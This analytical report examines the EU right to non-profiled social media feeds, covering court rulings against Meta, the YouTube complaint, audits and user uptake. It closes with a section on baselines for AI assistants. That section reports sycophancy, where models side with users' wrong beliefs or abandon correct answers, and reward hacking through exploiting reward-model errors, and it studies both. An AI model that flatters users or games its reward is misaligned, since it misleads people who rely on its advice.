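A feed can also profile a reader without optimizing for clicks or viewing time. For example, a feed that predicts which posts she will later consider worth her time has to evaluate her interests. A platform may offer such a feed but can't count it as the non-profiled option.

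It isn't always clear where profiling begins. To list the most-watched videos in a user's country, a platform needs to know roughly where she is, but it hardly evaluates her. It probably does evaluate her if it lists what is popular among women her age who watch cooking lessons. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Checkbox* that researchers have no agreed measure or threshold for distinguishing profiling from other ways of selecting content, such as by popularity.

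### Is using a follow list profiling?

A chronological feed also relies on personal data, because the accounts someone follows can reveal a lot about her politics, religion or health. Whether this makes the feed profiling depends on what "evaluate" means. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius discuss a person who declares that he is gay and then receives advertisements based on that. They think the company has arguably not evaluated him, because it only used what he told it.

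By the same reasoning, a platform that shows a woman the newest posts from accounts she follows is carrying out her instructions. If it recommends a fourth cycling club because she follows three, it is inferring her interests. A feed that shows only accounts she follows but ranks their posts by how likely she is to respond would be profiling her, although it might look much like a chronological feed. X's "Following" tab now ranks posts this way unless users switch it to time order.

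Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius were writing about advertising, and their "arguably" suggests the point is not settled. But authorities seem to accept chronological feeds. Coimisiún na Meán's *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026), an announcement by Ireland's media regulator, describes a profiled feed as one ranked by a system that learns from what people like, interact with or spend time on. Sorting by time involves no such learning. The Dutch court's order against Meta also treats a chronological feed as one kind of non-profiled system.

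Article 38 covers how the software selects content now, not how a person came to follow an account. The experiment on X suggests that a follow list can preserve the effects of earlier ranking, so the non-profiled option gives users something like the switch-off baseline.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* in September 2026. The guidelines advise platforms to present profiled and non-profiled options equally and not to nudge people toward profiling. Under the guidelines, platforms should also stop collecting and processing personal data to profile a user while the non-profiled option is on.

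Meta objected to the 2025 draft guidelines, arguing that neither the DSA nor the GDPR requires equal presentation or a stop to profiling. The objection is reasonable for Article 38, which covers only what recommendations are based on. The case for equal presentation is stronger under Article 25, because the DSA's preamble lists making one choice more prominent than another as an example of manipulative design. The GDPR also requires companies to collect only the data they need for a stated purpose, and ranking a feed the user has turned off is a weak reason to collect data. But the guidelines do not bind courts, so a judge may still agree with Meta.

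### Rules in China and the United States

China introduced a similar right before the EU did. Article 17 of its 2022 provisions on algorithmic recommendation requires services to offer either an option that does not target a user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn algorithmic recommendation off. Services must also let users select or delete the labels used to describe them. The provisions define algorithmic recommendation broadly enough to include ranking in general, so turning it off could in principle remove optimization as well as personalization. But a company can comply without an off switch by offering an option that does not target personal characteristics, such as a list of popular videos.

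New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, both from 2024, change the default for people under 18. A platform needs a parent's consent before it can show them what the laws call an "addictive feed".

| Law | Who is covered | How it works | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, DSA Article 38 | All users of very large platforms | User opts out of profiling | Has applied to the first designated platforms since August 2023 |
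| China, Article 17 | All users of recommendation services | User opts out | In force since March 2022 |
| New York | Under 18 | Off by default; a parent can consent | Takes effect 180 days after the attorney general's final rules; she proposed rules in September 2025 |
| California | Under 18 | Off by default; a parent can consent | A federal appeals court rejected most of an industry challenge in September 2025; the statute requires age checks from January 2027 |

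Both states define an "addictive feed" by whether the platform selects or ranks posts using information associated with the user or the user's device, regardless of whether the feed is addictive or maximizes engagement. A feed that shows everyone the same most-watched videos would fall outside the definition. Both laws are clearer than the DSA about follow lists, because they expressly exempt posts from accounts the user has subscribed to, as long as the platform doesn't use other information about the user to choose among them.

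A default reaches people who never open a settings menu, so the American approach could change the feeds of a much larger share of the users it covers. That approach also gives the decision to a parent and requires platforms to know who is a minor. The European and Chinese rules avoid both problems but rely on people to find the option and use it.

### What appears when profiling is off

The European Commission's *The impact of the Digital Services Act on digital platforms* lists TikTok, Facebook and Instagram as platforms that let users turn off the personalized feed. The replacements vary widely. In 2023, TikTok announced that it would instead show popular videos from the user's area and around the world. Meta announced that users could limit Reels, its short videos, to accounts they follow, newest first, and get search results based only on the words they typed.

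Mohanlal's *Investigation* describes how Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, tested how easily people could reach a non-profiled feed. All the social networks it examined offered one, so they formally complied with Article 38. But Facebook and Snapchat put theirs on a separate page, and TikTok users had to press and hold a video to reach the option. TikTok and Snapchat remembered the choice, while Facebook returned to the profiled feed whenever a user closed and reopened the app. The table combines these findings with later changes at Meta and a 2026 complaint about YouTube.

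| Service | What users see without profiling | How they get there | Does the choice last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Popular videos | Press and hold a video | Yes |
| Facebook before 2026 | Newest posts from friends, groups and followed pages | Separate "Feeds" page | No |
| Facebook and Instagram in the Netherlands since January 2026 | Newest posts from followed accounts | Control on the home page and in Reels | Yes |
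| YouTube | Empty home page, with suggestions beside a video once it is playing | Turn off watch history | Yes, with a constant prompt to turn it back on |

These options would be poor substitutes for one another in research. On TikTok, switching profiling off removes only personalization. On Facebook, it also removes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and on YouTube's home page it removes everything. A researcher who found that turning profiling off reduced viewing on YouTube more than on TikTok could not conclude that YouTube's profiling had a larger effect on viewing.

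### Bits of Freedom v Meta

In April 2025, Bits of Freedom and three other organizations complained about Facebook and Instagram to the Irish regulator, which has the main national responsibility for Meta because the company's European subsidiary is in Ireland. In September, with a Dutch parliamentary election due on 29 October, Bits of Freedom also took Meta to the District Court of Amsterdam, using a fast procedure for urgent cases.

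The court ruled on 2 October. Meta offered a chronological feed but did not display it prominently, and the apps went back to the profiled feed after a user closed them (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*). The judge found that several parts of the apps lacked the direct and easy access that Article 27(3) requires. These included Instagram's home page on Android, Facebook's home page and the Reels sections of both services.

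The court also considered the resets contrary to Article 25. In the reasoning Fabbri quotes in *Ineffective by design*, the court said that choosing the non-profiled feed takes a deliberate action, so moving to another part of the app could not plausibly count as a decision to undo it. It added that making people choose again each time they opened the app "leads to choice fatigue and an infringement of users’ autonomy".

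The court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice permanent and put the control where people could easily find it. These orders covered only users in the Netherlands. Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day it did not fully comply, up to €5 million.

Meta argued that the measures should apply only until the election and that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. Fabbri observes that, together, these arguments meant Meta would never have had to comply. On 28 October, the day before the election, the appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of the year, so the lawsuit did not secure the new controls in time for the vote that had made it urgent.

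Meta introduced the redesign on 6 January 2026, just over three months after the ruling. It had said it would need about twice that long at a minimum. About 4 percent of users were to keep the old interface until mid-March because Meta was still fixing technical problems. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) noted that this was a small percentage but a significant number of people, and held that Meta's wish for more time did not outweigh the case for immediate measures.

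The appeal judgment of 10 March left the orders in place and doubled the ceiling on penalties to €10 million. This is the most Meta could owe for disobeying the orders, and the court did not fine it that amount. The daily penalty stayed at €100,000, so Meta would reach the new ceiling after 100 days instead of 50. The court considered the old ceiling too weak an incentive for a company of Meta's size. Bits of Freedom had asked for a ceiling of €100 million.

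In Instagram's iPhone app, a small "v" beside "For You" opens a menu with the non-profiled feed. Bits of Freedom argued that people might not notice it, but the appeal court thought it sufficiently plausible that users would recognize the "v" as a common symbol for a dropdown menu.

The court did not decide whether a platform may remove functions from the non-profiled version. Bits of Freedom had complained that people who chose this version got a noticeably different interface without some essential features. But the lower court found that the group had not attached any claim to this complaint, and on appeal the group neither properly challenged that finding nor added a claim. The question is important because if a platform can make the non-profiled version worse in other ways, many people may prefer the profiled feed for reasons unrelated to profiling.

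In the second ruling, the appeal judges did not reconsider whether Meta had broken the law. *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom*, published by the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), reports that Meta withdrew all its substantive objections one working day before the hearing. Meta still denies breaking the law and has said it will argue this in full proceedings. Both rulings are provisional, and the detailed interpretation of Articles 25 and 27(3) of the DSA rests on a single judgment from a fast procedure.

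Meta has also taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but will not reassess the facts. Fabbri thinks a decision for Bits of Freedom could influence how other EU countries apply the DSA, while a decision for Meta might let it bring back the design it uses elsewhere. Since the appeal mainly concerned urgency and penalties, the Supreme Court may have little reason to explain what "directly and easily accessible" means.

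By August 2026, Meta appeared to be following all the orders, according to Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026). Checking this had been difficult because Meta introduced the changes in stages and often tested different versions of the same screen on different groups. When testers saw an unexpected interface, they couldn't tell whether they had found an experiment, a bug or a refusal to comply. The two sides were still discussing whether Meta had met the deadline.

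### YouTube's empty page

In March 2026, EDRi filed a complaint with Belgium's telecommunications regulator about YouTube, which Google owns. According to EDRi's *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), people could get recommendations without profiling only by turning off their YouTube watch history. This took at least five steps on the website and seven in the Android app. YouTube didn't mention the non-profiled option on any of the screens, and on some it warned that personalized features in other Google services might stop working.

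Users who completed the steps got a blank home page with a prompt to turn their watch history back on, and doing so took two clicks. EDRi argues that the hidden route breaches Article 27(3) and that the warnings and constant prompt breach Article 25. It also objects that Google has tied the option to the unrelated choice of whether to keep a watch history, since people may want a list of what they have watched without wanting YouTube to use it for recommendations.

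It is less clear whether the blank page itself breaches Article 38. The article requires platforms to offer a non-profiled option "for each of their recommender systems". EDRi argues that the home page has its own recommender system and that Google has removed it instead of providing an alternative version. This seems the more natural reading, because the article presupposes that users will still get recommendations of some kind. But an empty page doesn't profile anyone, and some people would rather search for videos than have them suggested. YouTube gave a similar reason when it introduced the blank page in August 2023, well before the complaint.

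YouTube shows suggestions beside a video once a user plays it, and EDRi cites this as evidence that Google could also fill the home page with suggestions. EDRi could not confirm from the outside that the suggestions beside videos are not based on profiling, so it says only that they are "presumably" not.

EDRi suggests that the home page show popular videos or those that other people have watched most in the past hour, day or week. Users could browse such a list without being profiled, but it could still be optimized for engagement. EDRi also praises PeerTube, a free video platform where people can sort by newest, most popular or most liked, though only sorting by newest is clearly non-optimizing.

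### What auditors checked

Every year, very large platforms must pay for an independent audit of their compliance. Solarova and colleagues compared the public versions of the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited the first three platforms, and KPMG audited TikTok.

EY reported that it had inspected Facebook and Instagram and found the choice of recommender system "directly and easily accessible" on both. In October 2025, the Amsterdam court reached the opposite conclusion about much of both services. Meta could have changed the interface in between, and the court may have applied a stricter standard. But EY used nearly identical wording in its reports on two rather different apps, which gives little confidence that the auditors tried the option on every screen or after reopening the app.

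EY said it had compared YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the settings and found that the settings influenced the system's main parameters. It did not report how large the influence was. KPMG could not determine whether TikTok's options had worked properly throughout the audit period, because it did not have enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender systems.

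Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted such limits, while other platforms received positive ones on no better evidence. A company might therefore look more compliant because its auditor examined it less critically. But the researchers could not see the confidential parts of the reports, which may contain more detailed tests.

They also argue that confirming that a non-profiled mode exists doesn't show whether it removes profiling or only reduces some of the data that goes into it. They recommend audits in which software imitates users and records what the platform shows it. For Article 38, auditors could create two accounts with the same location, language and follow list, then have one watch dieting videos and the other watch football. After turning profiling off on both, they would compare the next few hundred recommendations.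 If the dieting account still received more dieting videos, its past behavior was probably still influencing the feed.

The auditors would also need pairs of accounts with identical histories, since two feeds can differ by chance or because the platform is running an experiment. Even a perfect result would show only that the feed did not depend on the user's history, so a platform could pass by giving both accounts the same list of highly engaging videos.

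### Action by regulators

The Irish regulator opened two formal investigations into Facebook and Instagram on 5 May 2026, more than a year after the complaint described in EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026). The regulator is examining whether people can easily select and change their recommender system (Article 27) and whether the interfaces manipulate them away from the non-profiled option (Article 25). It can fine Meta up to 6 percent of turnover. The investigations do not cover Article 38, which the DSA leaves to the Commission to enforce.

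The Commission has concentrated on the profiled feeds themselves. Isola's (2026) *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* lists preliminary findings against TikTok on addictive design in February 2026 and on the protection of minors in July. The Commission also issued preliminary findings about addictive design at Meta in July. On 6 November, the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* announced a further preliminary finding about "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches videos about sadness or body image receives more and more of them.

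The November finding is based on Articles 34 and 35, which require very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The finding is preliminary, and TikTok can contest it. If the Commission confirms it, TikTok may have to change its default feed, which would also help users who never look for the non-profiled option.

The Commission has not officially interpreted Article 27(3), according to Fabbri, perhaps partly because it lacks evidence. In August 2025, it invited bids for research into how people interact with recommender systems, including how often they switch to a non-profiled one. Meta argues that the matter belongs to the Commission and European regulators, not to national courts. Fabbri considers that argument legally unsound because people can also enforce the DSA through those courts. For now, the most detailed instructions on how to offer the option come from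 an Amsterdam judge and apply to two apps in one country.

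## Do people use non-personalized options, and do they gain control?

No very large platform appears to have published how many of its EU users have turned profiling off. In surveys, about a fifth of people say they would like a non-personalized feed, but evidence from other settings suggests that few look for such options. People who find and use one avoid predictions about themselves, but they may have little control over what they see instead.

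### How many people choose one?

The European Commission doesn't seem to have good figures either, since Fabbri reports that it was still seeking outside research on the question in August 2025. The yearly audits don't help because, according to Solarova and colleagues, they overlook how users experience the controls.

The best behavioral figure comes from the 2023 experiment on X, where 24 percent of participants said they were already using the chronological feed. That is a lot for a feed that wasn't the default, but X offered it on a tab beside the ranked feed, which is much easier to find than most non-profiled options. The figure is also self-reported, collected by a polling firm.

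*Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024) reports a late 2022 survey that asked 6,217 people in Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States which option they would prefer for their social media feeds.

| Preferred feed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Recommendations based on what they had watched or read before | 37.8% |
| Recommendations based on the choices of similar users | 18.1% |
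| Content in random order | 19.4% |
| Don't know | 24.7% |

About 26 percent of respondents who expressed a view chose the random feed. The survey may understate demand, because it didn't offer a chronological feed, which many people would probably prefer. It may also overstate demand, because ticking a box takes less effort than changing a setting and living with the result.

People who worried about privacy or knew more about recommendation algorithms were more likely to choose the random feed, while frequent social media users were less likely to. Believing that social media is harmful made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for other factors.

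Even people who switch to a non-personalized feed may not stay with it. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), an interview study, describes at least one participant who turned personalization off and later turned it back on because that feed was much less relevant and engaging.

### The argument from autonomy

An option can be valuable even if few people use it. The argument for offering a non-profiled feed has three premises:

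1. People have a standing interest in directing what they see.
2. A profiled feed weakens that direction.
3. A non-profiled alternative restores it.

The first premise is plausible as long as "directing" doesn't mean choosing every item. A woman who buys a newspaper lets an editor choose her reading, but she still directs it if she knows an editor is choosing and can buy a different paper. She has an interest in being able to switch even while she is happy with her current paper.

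However, *Contesting personalized recommender systems* cites studies in which fewer than half of users in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States knew that recommender systems curated their social media feeds. Someone who thinks she sees everything her friends post hasn't decided to let a system choose for her.

Platforms dispute that people gain control by choosing a non-personalized option. Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), which challenges California's law on feeds for minors, argues that the company's ranking reflects users' expressed interests and past activity, and that users can ask to see more or less of some kinds of content. If this is right, a personalized feed shows users what they want to see.

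A judge has described such feeds in similar terms. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Judge Edward Davila declined to suspend the law's restrictions on personalized feeds for Meta, TikTok and Google while their lawsuits continue. He called the companies' selection of posts "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". The dispute was about whether the feeds count as the companies' own speech, not whether users control them. Still, if a feed only reflects users' perceived interests, it is hard to see how it could weaken their control.

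But the comparison with a mirror leaves out the platform's own choices. The user supplies the behavior, but the platform chooses the goal and settings such as how much weight to give a reply or a like. The companies made much the same point to Davila when they argued that their employees had decided to make engagement the goal.

Her behavior may also be a poor guide to what she wants. *PILOT* (2025), a paper on tools for designing feeds, points out that viewing, liking and sharing may not match what a person deliberately wants. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists the app's highly personalized recommender system among its addictive features. Fabbri quotes a similar preliminary finding about Meta, that such recommendations help shift the brain into "autopilot mode". If these findings are correct, an hour of viewing is weak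 evidence that someone wanted to spend the hour that way.

Some users steer profiled feeds on purpose. Participants in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* described liking posts or following people to tell the algorithm what they wanted. So the second premise seems true of people who don't know how the feed responds to them, or whose habits differ from their wishes, but it is less convincing for someone who has deliberately trained her feed and likes the result.

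Whether turning off profiling restores control depends on which alternative the platform offers. In a chronological feed, a user can decide whose posts appear by changing which accounts she follows, even if earlier ranking influenced those choices. In TikTok's list of popular videos, her reactions don't affect what comes next. She could have more influence over the profiled feed, where she can at least mark a video "Not Interested".

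TikTok's non-personalized option lets users avoid being profiled, which is valuable to anyone who objects to profiling, but it doesn't let them choose their videos. The European Commission (2025) therefore overstates what TikTok users gain when it tells people that with such options, "you have control over what you see online".

### Do people like chronological feeds less?

In the Meta experiment, people with chronological feeds spent about a fifth less time on Facebook, perhaps because they liked these feeds less. But people don't always value the extra time they spend on a ranked feed. A woman who opens the app for photos of her sister's new baby might see them at once in a ranked feed, then spend twenty minutes watching videos she doesn't care about.

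When asked what they value, people sometimes favor personalization. Twitter users surveyed by Milli and colleagues liked the political tweets in their ranked feed less than those in the chronological feed, but slightly preferred the ranked feed's tweets overall. In the six-country survey, 56 percent of respondents chose one of the two personalized feeds.

Stated preferences have other limits. People may claim more respectable tastes than they have, and they can't easily judge a feed they have never tried. A more informative study would let people use each feed for a month and then choose one, with both equally easy to keep. If most chose the ranked feed, that would be a good reason not to impose a chronological one on everybody, but it wouldn't justify taking the option away from people who prefer it.

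### Does low use mean indifference?

If few people turn profiling off, that may be because few people mind it. The best recent evidence on this concerns a different setting, Instagram's "Take a Break", which reminds people to pause after a long session. Figures on its use became public in August 2026, at a trial in which four US states accused Meta of misleading the public about the safety of its apps.

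Teenagers originally had to turn the reminder on themselves. George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, testified that about 0.2 percent did, according to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, confirmed a figure of 1 to 2 percent and said Meta had never disclosed it, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The two men may have been counting different things. Meta had, however, told the public that more than 90 percent of teenagers who set the reminder kept it.

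Fortune (2026) reported that Mosseri objected to the emphasis on low usage and pointed out that Meta had introduced many other features for teenagers. Meta's lawyer noted that even two in 1,000 amounted to hundreds of thousands of teenagers. An option therefore doesn't seem worthless just because only a small percentage of people use it.

Volichenko also testified that Meta had considered turning the reminder on by default but refused because this would likely lower its main usage figures. Meta apparently expected many teenagers to leave the reminder on, since the figures would hardly have fallen if teenagers had firmly disliked it and turned it off.

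Meta later turned such tools on by default in special accounts for under-18s. In 2025, it said 97 percent of users aged 13 to 15 kept the default restrictions. Under-16s need a parent's consent to turn these off, so the figure doesn't show that they wanted them. The low figure before the change and the high figure after it both suggest that people tend to stay with whatever setting they are given, especially when changing it takes effort.

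Findings about teenagers and break reminders may not apply to adults choosing a feed. A platform could test the explanations for low use by randomly assigning new users to three groups. The first would get a profiled feed, with the non-profiled feed five taps away. The second would have to choose between the two feeds on a screen that presented them equally. The third would start with the non-profiled feed and could leave it with one tap. The table shows invented results that would fit three different explanations.

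| Explanation for low use | Five taps away | Must choose | Non-profiled by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| People don't care which feed they have | 1% | 50% | 95% |
| A fifth want the option but don't reach it | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| Nearly everyone prefers profiling | 1% | 2% | 2% |

The figures show the share of each group using the non-profiled feed. All three explanations predict the same 1 percent when the option is hard to reach, which is roughly the situation on several platforms today. Researchers would need the other two groups to distinguish the explanations. In a real population, different explanations would apply to different people, and researchers would need to measure use again after a month or two because some people would change their minds after trying the feed.

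Meta probably has the data for a rougher test. After the Dutch ruling, it made the chronological feed easier to find and keep selected in the Netherlands but not in the rest of the EU. If use rose much more among Dutch users than among Belgians, the old design was probably keeping people from using the feed. Publicity about the lawsuit could also have increased use, so researchers would want to see whether the rise lasted.

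### Do finer controls work better?

A user who turns off profiling to see fewer dieting videos also loses the cycling recommendations she likes. Reviglio and Fabbri, in *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*, call the usefulness of a completely non-personalized feed "quite debatable" and suggest letting users decide what percentage of their feed is personalized. *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act* (Fabbri, 2026) describes a working test platform that included this idea. People could set how many videos each of two algorithms recommended and adjust sliders for topics and diversity.

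According to *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), most existing controls mainly let people remove things from what the platform would show anyway. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) used automated accounts to test one such control, TikTok's "Not Interested" button. They had one account watch cooking videos, then copied its viewing history to new accounts, so the copies started with the same history but could react differently to the next 200 videos.

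| What the account did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in its feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them and then pressed "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The lowest figure did not differ significantly from the figure for an account with no history. Kaplan and colleagues then ran fifteen more tests, five each on cooking, fitness and sports betting. "Not Interested" reduced the unwanted videos significantly more than skipping did in ten of them.

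The effect didn't always last. In 11 of the 15 tests, accounts that resumed watching a topic they had been skipping received significantly more of it than accounts that kept skipping it. Among accounts that had pressed "Not Interested", this happened in five of the 15 tests.

Whether that is a fault depends on the person. Someone who has rediscovered an interest in cooking would want the videos back, but someone trying to give up gambling who watches a betting clip in a weak moment would want TikTok to keep following the earlier instruction. The software can't distinguish these cases from viewing alone, but it could if users were able to set a lasting rule, such as no betting videos until further notice.

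Real people would probably get weaker results, since the automated accounts pressed the button on every video they recognized as on-topic. The button is also hard to find because users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video. Some participants in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* said that platforms responded slowly or poorly to such feedback. Pershan and McCrosky cite Mozilla research which found that YouTube's feedback tools gave people no meaningful control.

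TikTok and Instagram also let people reset their recommendations. The tests suggest that a person who goes back to her old habits after a reset could have much the same feed again within a few hundred videos. After new accounts searched for cooking and watched 25 videos, cooking made up 44.5 percent of the next 200 videos in their feeds, compared with 8.5 percent for accounts that skipped everything.

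Topic settings let people state their interests without reacting to one video after another. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, sorts a user's inferred interests into categories such as travel and food, with subcategories such as traditional snacks. Users can select the ones they want and give each a weight. This allows much finer choices than an on-off switch, but Reviglio and Fabbri warn that people may not notice or use such controls.

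Earlier studies cited in *PILOT* found that giving people control can improve their satisfaction, their understanding of a system and their sense of agency. In one of them, people given the same recommender adjusted it in very different ways, which suggests that no single alternative feed would suit everyone. But a slider could give someone a sense of agency without changing her feed much.

Platforms could also ask people which posts they want to see more of and rank by their answers. Milli and colleagues produced less angry timelines this way. This method takes less work than setting up topics, though it wouldn't count as a non-profiled option.

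### Choosing someone else's feed

Users can also get more control by choosing who selects the posts they see. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets anyone build a feed that other users can add to their menus. One feed shows only posts from verified news organizations, and another promotes artists with few followers. *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024), by the network's developers, argues that the trouble with recommendation algorithms comes from central control, secrecy and the pursuit of engagement. The developers think good algorithms are still useful, particularly for new users who follow few accounts.

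Choosing a feed that someone else runs is much like choosing a newspaper. The reader doesn't have to adjust anything, and she can leave if she dislikes the selection. The people who run the feeds do the work. In *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) interviewed 24 of these people and two developers of feed-building tools, and collected data on 88,302 feeds.

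Most of these feeds have almost no audience. Bluesky doesn't reveal who views a feed or adds it to a menu, so Zhou and colleagues counted "likes". Only 49,069 feeds had any likes. Among those, the median was 3, and 121 had more than 1,000.

The likes add up to about 1.32 million, and the researchers found 33.2 million accounts. If every like came from a different person, 4 percent of accounts would have liked a feed. The true share is probably much lower, because many people like several feeds. *Bluesky* (2024), an earlier study of the network, found that people who liked any feed liked more than fourteen on average. If that still holds, fewer than 100,000 people account for all the likes, or about 0.3 percent of accounts. But people can use a feed without liking it, so actual use could be considerably higher.

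Low use of alternative feeds may also be weaker evidence of low interest on Bluesky than on other platforms. Bluesky's default in 2024 was already a chronological feed of followed accounts, so people who only wanted to avoid engagement-based ranking didn't need to look for another feed.

The feeds vary in quality, partly because most of their creators are unpaid hobbyists. Most of the creators Zhou and colleagues interviewed select posts by keyword, and some said they didn't fully understand the filters they had written and tried not to touch them. Creators also can't see the detailed data Bluesky has on how people use their feeds. This makes it hard for them to improve a feed, though it would also make it hard to maximize engagement.

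A simple feed can still attract people interested in its subject. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a Bluesky feed that finds posts about academic papers from the accounts a person follows and shows the newest first. It gained users through recommendations and reposts, without advertisements or paid participants. Facebook's chronological feed also sorts posts by time, but it isn't limited to one topic.

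## What could serve as a baseline for an AI assistant?

A chronological feed doesn't need predictions because other people have already written the posts, so the software only has to sort them by date. An AI assistant has no existing answers to sort because it generates each one when someone asks for it. AI Forensics, in *Governing AI Search*, calls this a fundamental difference from ordinary online content.

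Suppose a woman tells an AI assistant that she is sure she wants to leave her job and spend her savings on opening a café, and asks for advice. The language model behind the assistant generates its answer one word at a time, using the probability of each possible next word. If it ignored those probabilities, the answer would be gibberish. The probabilities come from training, so any baseline that can answer her depends on what a developer trained a model to do.

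### How training shapes the answer

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the three training stages that most developers use. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. A model with only this training might continue the woman's message with more of her story, or with replies from strangers on a forum. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on selected examples of requests and responses, and it starts to answer her.

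In preference training, people or automated judges compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. Developers often first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This resembles engagement-based ranking, except that the developer optimizes in advance and mostly uses the reactions of people other than the user.

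### The reference model

If developers maximized the reward alone, the assistant might learn to exploit errors in the reward model. They therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, which is a fixed copy of an earlier version. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective, which in words is:

maximize: average reward − β × distance from the reference model

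The distance, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(new probability ÷ reference probability) over the trained model's answers. The number β sets how heavily this distance counts.

Suppose 40 percent of the reference model's answers encourage the woman and the other 60 percent urge caution. The reward model scores encouragement as 1 and caution as 0, and β is 1.

| Share of encouraging answers | Average reward | Distance | Reward minus distance |
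|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (same as the reference model) | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 64% | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The best share of encouraging answers is 64 percent. This comes from multiplying each answer's reference probability by e^(reward ÷ β) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, which gives 0.4e ÷ (0.4e + 0.6) = 0.64. If β were 0.5, the share would rise to 83 percent.

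The reference model is a natural baseline because the developer already has it and the objective measures the distance from it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use it as the baseline for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's belief even when it is wrong. They derive the smallest change to the rewards that would keep preference training from making a model more sycophantic than it was before. For the café question, this change would take 1 point off the score for encouragement, which would bring the share of encouraging answers back to 40 percent.

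But 40 percent may not be the right amount of encouragement. The reference model is often the instruction-tuned one, so it reflects the developer's choice of example answers. The penalty also has a different purpose. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) write in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers use it to keep the assistant close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. Some developers have dropped it for tasks that a simple rule can grade. Another method replaces the reference model with a newer version during training, so by the end the reference may itself have had a lot of preference training.

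### Eight candidates

The table compares the baselines that a researcher might set against the woman's usual assistant.

| Baseline | What the comparison isolates | What the baseline leaves in | Could she live with it as a setting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | The whole effect of consulting one | Advice from friends, books and other tools | Yes, but it gives no advice |
| Ordinary web search | Getting a written answer instead of links | The ranking of the search results | Yes |
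| Pretrained model | All later training | Patterns in the text it learned from | Hardly |
| Model before preference training | Training on comparisons between answers | The developer's example answers | Probably, with rougher answers |
| Same model, memory and personalization off | Use of stored information about her | All the training, and whatever she says in the chat | Yes |
| Version not tuned for approval or return visits | The pursuit of those two goals | All other training | Yes, if a developer built one |
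| Frozen older version | Changes since that version | The older version's own tuning | For a while |
| Conversation on an unrelated topic | What the assistant says about the café | The general effects of chatting with it | No |

The pretrained model comes closest to a non-optimizing baseline because its developer trained it to predict text, not to please a reader. But it is awkward to test. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) notes that such models are not trained to take turns or follow instructions, so researchers have to write an opening that prompts a response, and the result may depend on that opening.

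Recent pretrained models have also learned from other assistants' text. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that OLMo 2's pretraining data contain assistant transcripts, whereas the Pile, an older collection, predates the existence of such transcripts in meaningful quantities. For the same reason, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, as a relatively "clean" example.

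The choice of training stage can reverse a result. *Olmo 3* (2025) released its model at every stage, which let Yang and colleagues run three sycophancy tests on each version. The first counts how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. The second counts how often it sides with the user's stated opinion. The third averages several measures of flattering or evasive advice.

| OLMo 3 7B | Gives up correct answers | Sides with user's opinion | Flattering or evasive advice |
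|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 78.4% | 71.6% | 52.9% |
| After instruction tuning | 60.5% | 79.6% | 83.9% |
| After preference training | 63.8% | 81.8% | 87.9% |
| Released | 67.9% | 93.5% | 86.8% |
| *Released minus pretrained* | −10.5 | +21.9 | +33.9 |
| *Released minus instruction-tuned* | +7.4 | +13.9 | +2.9 |

Compared with the pretrained model, the released model gives up fewer correct answers. Compared with the instruction-tuned model, it gives up more.

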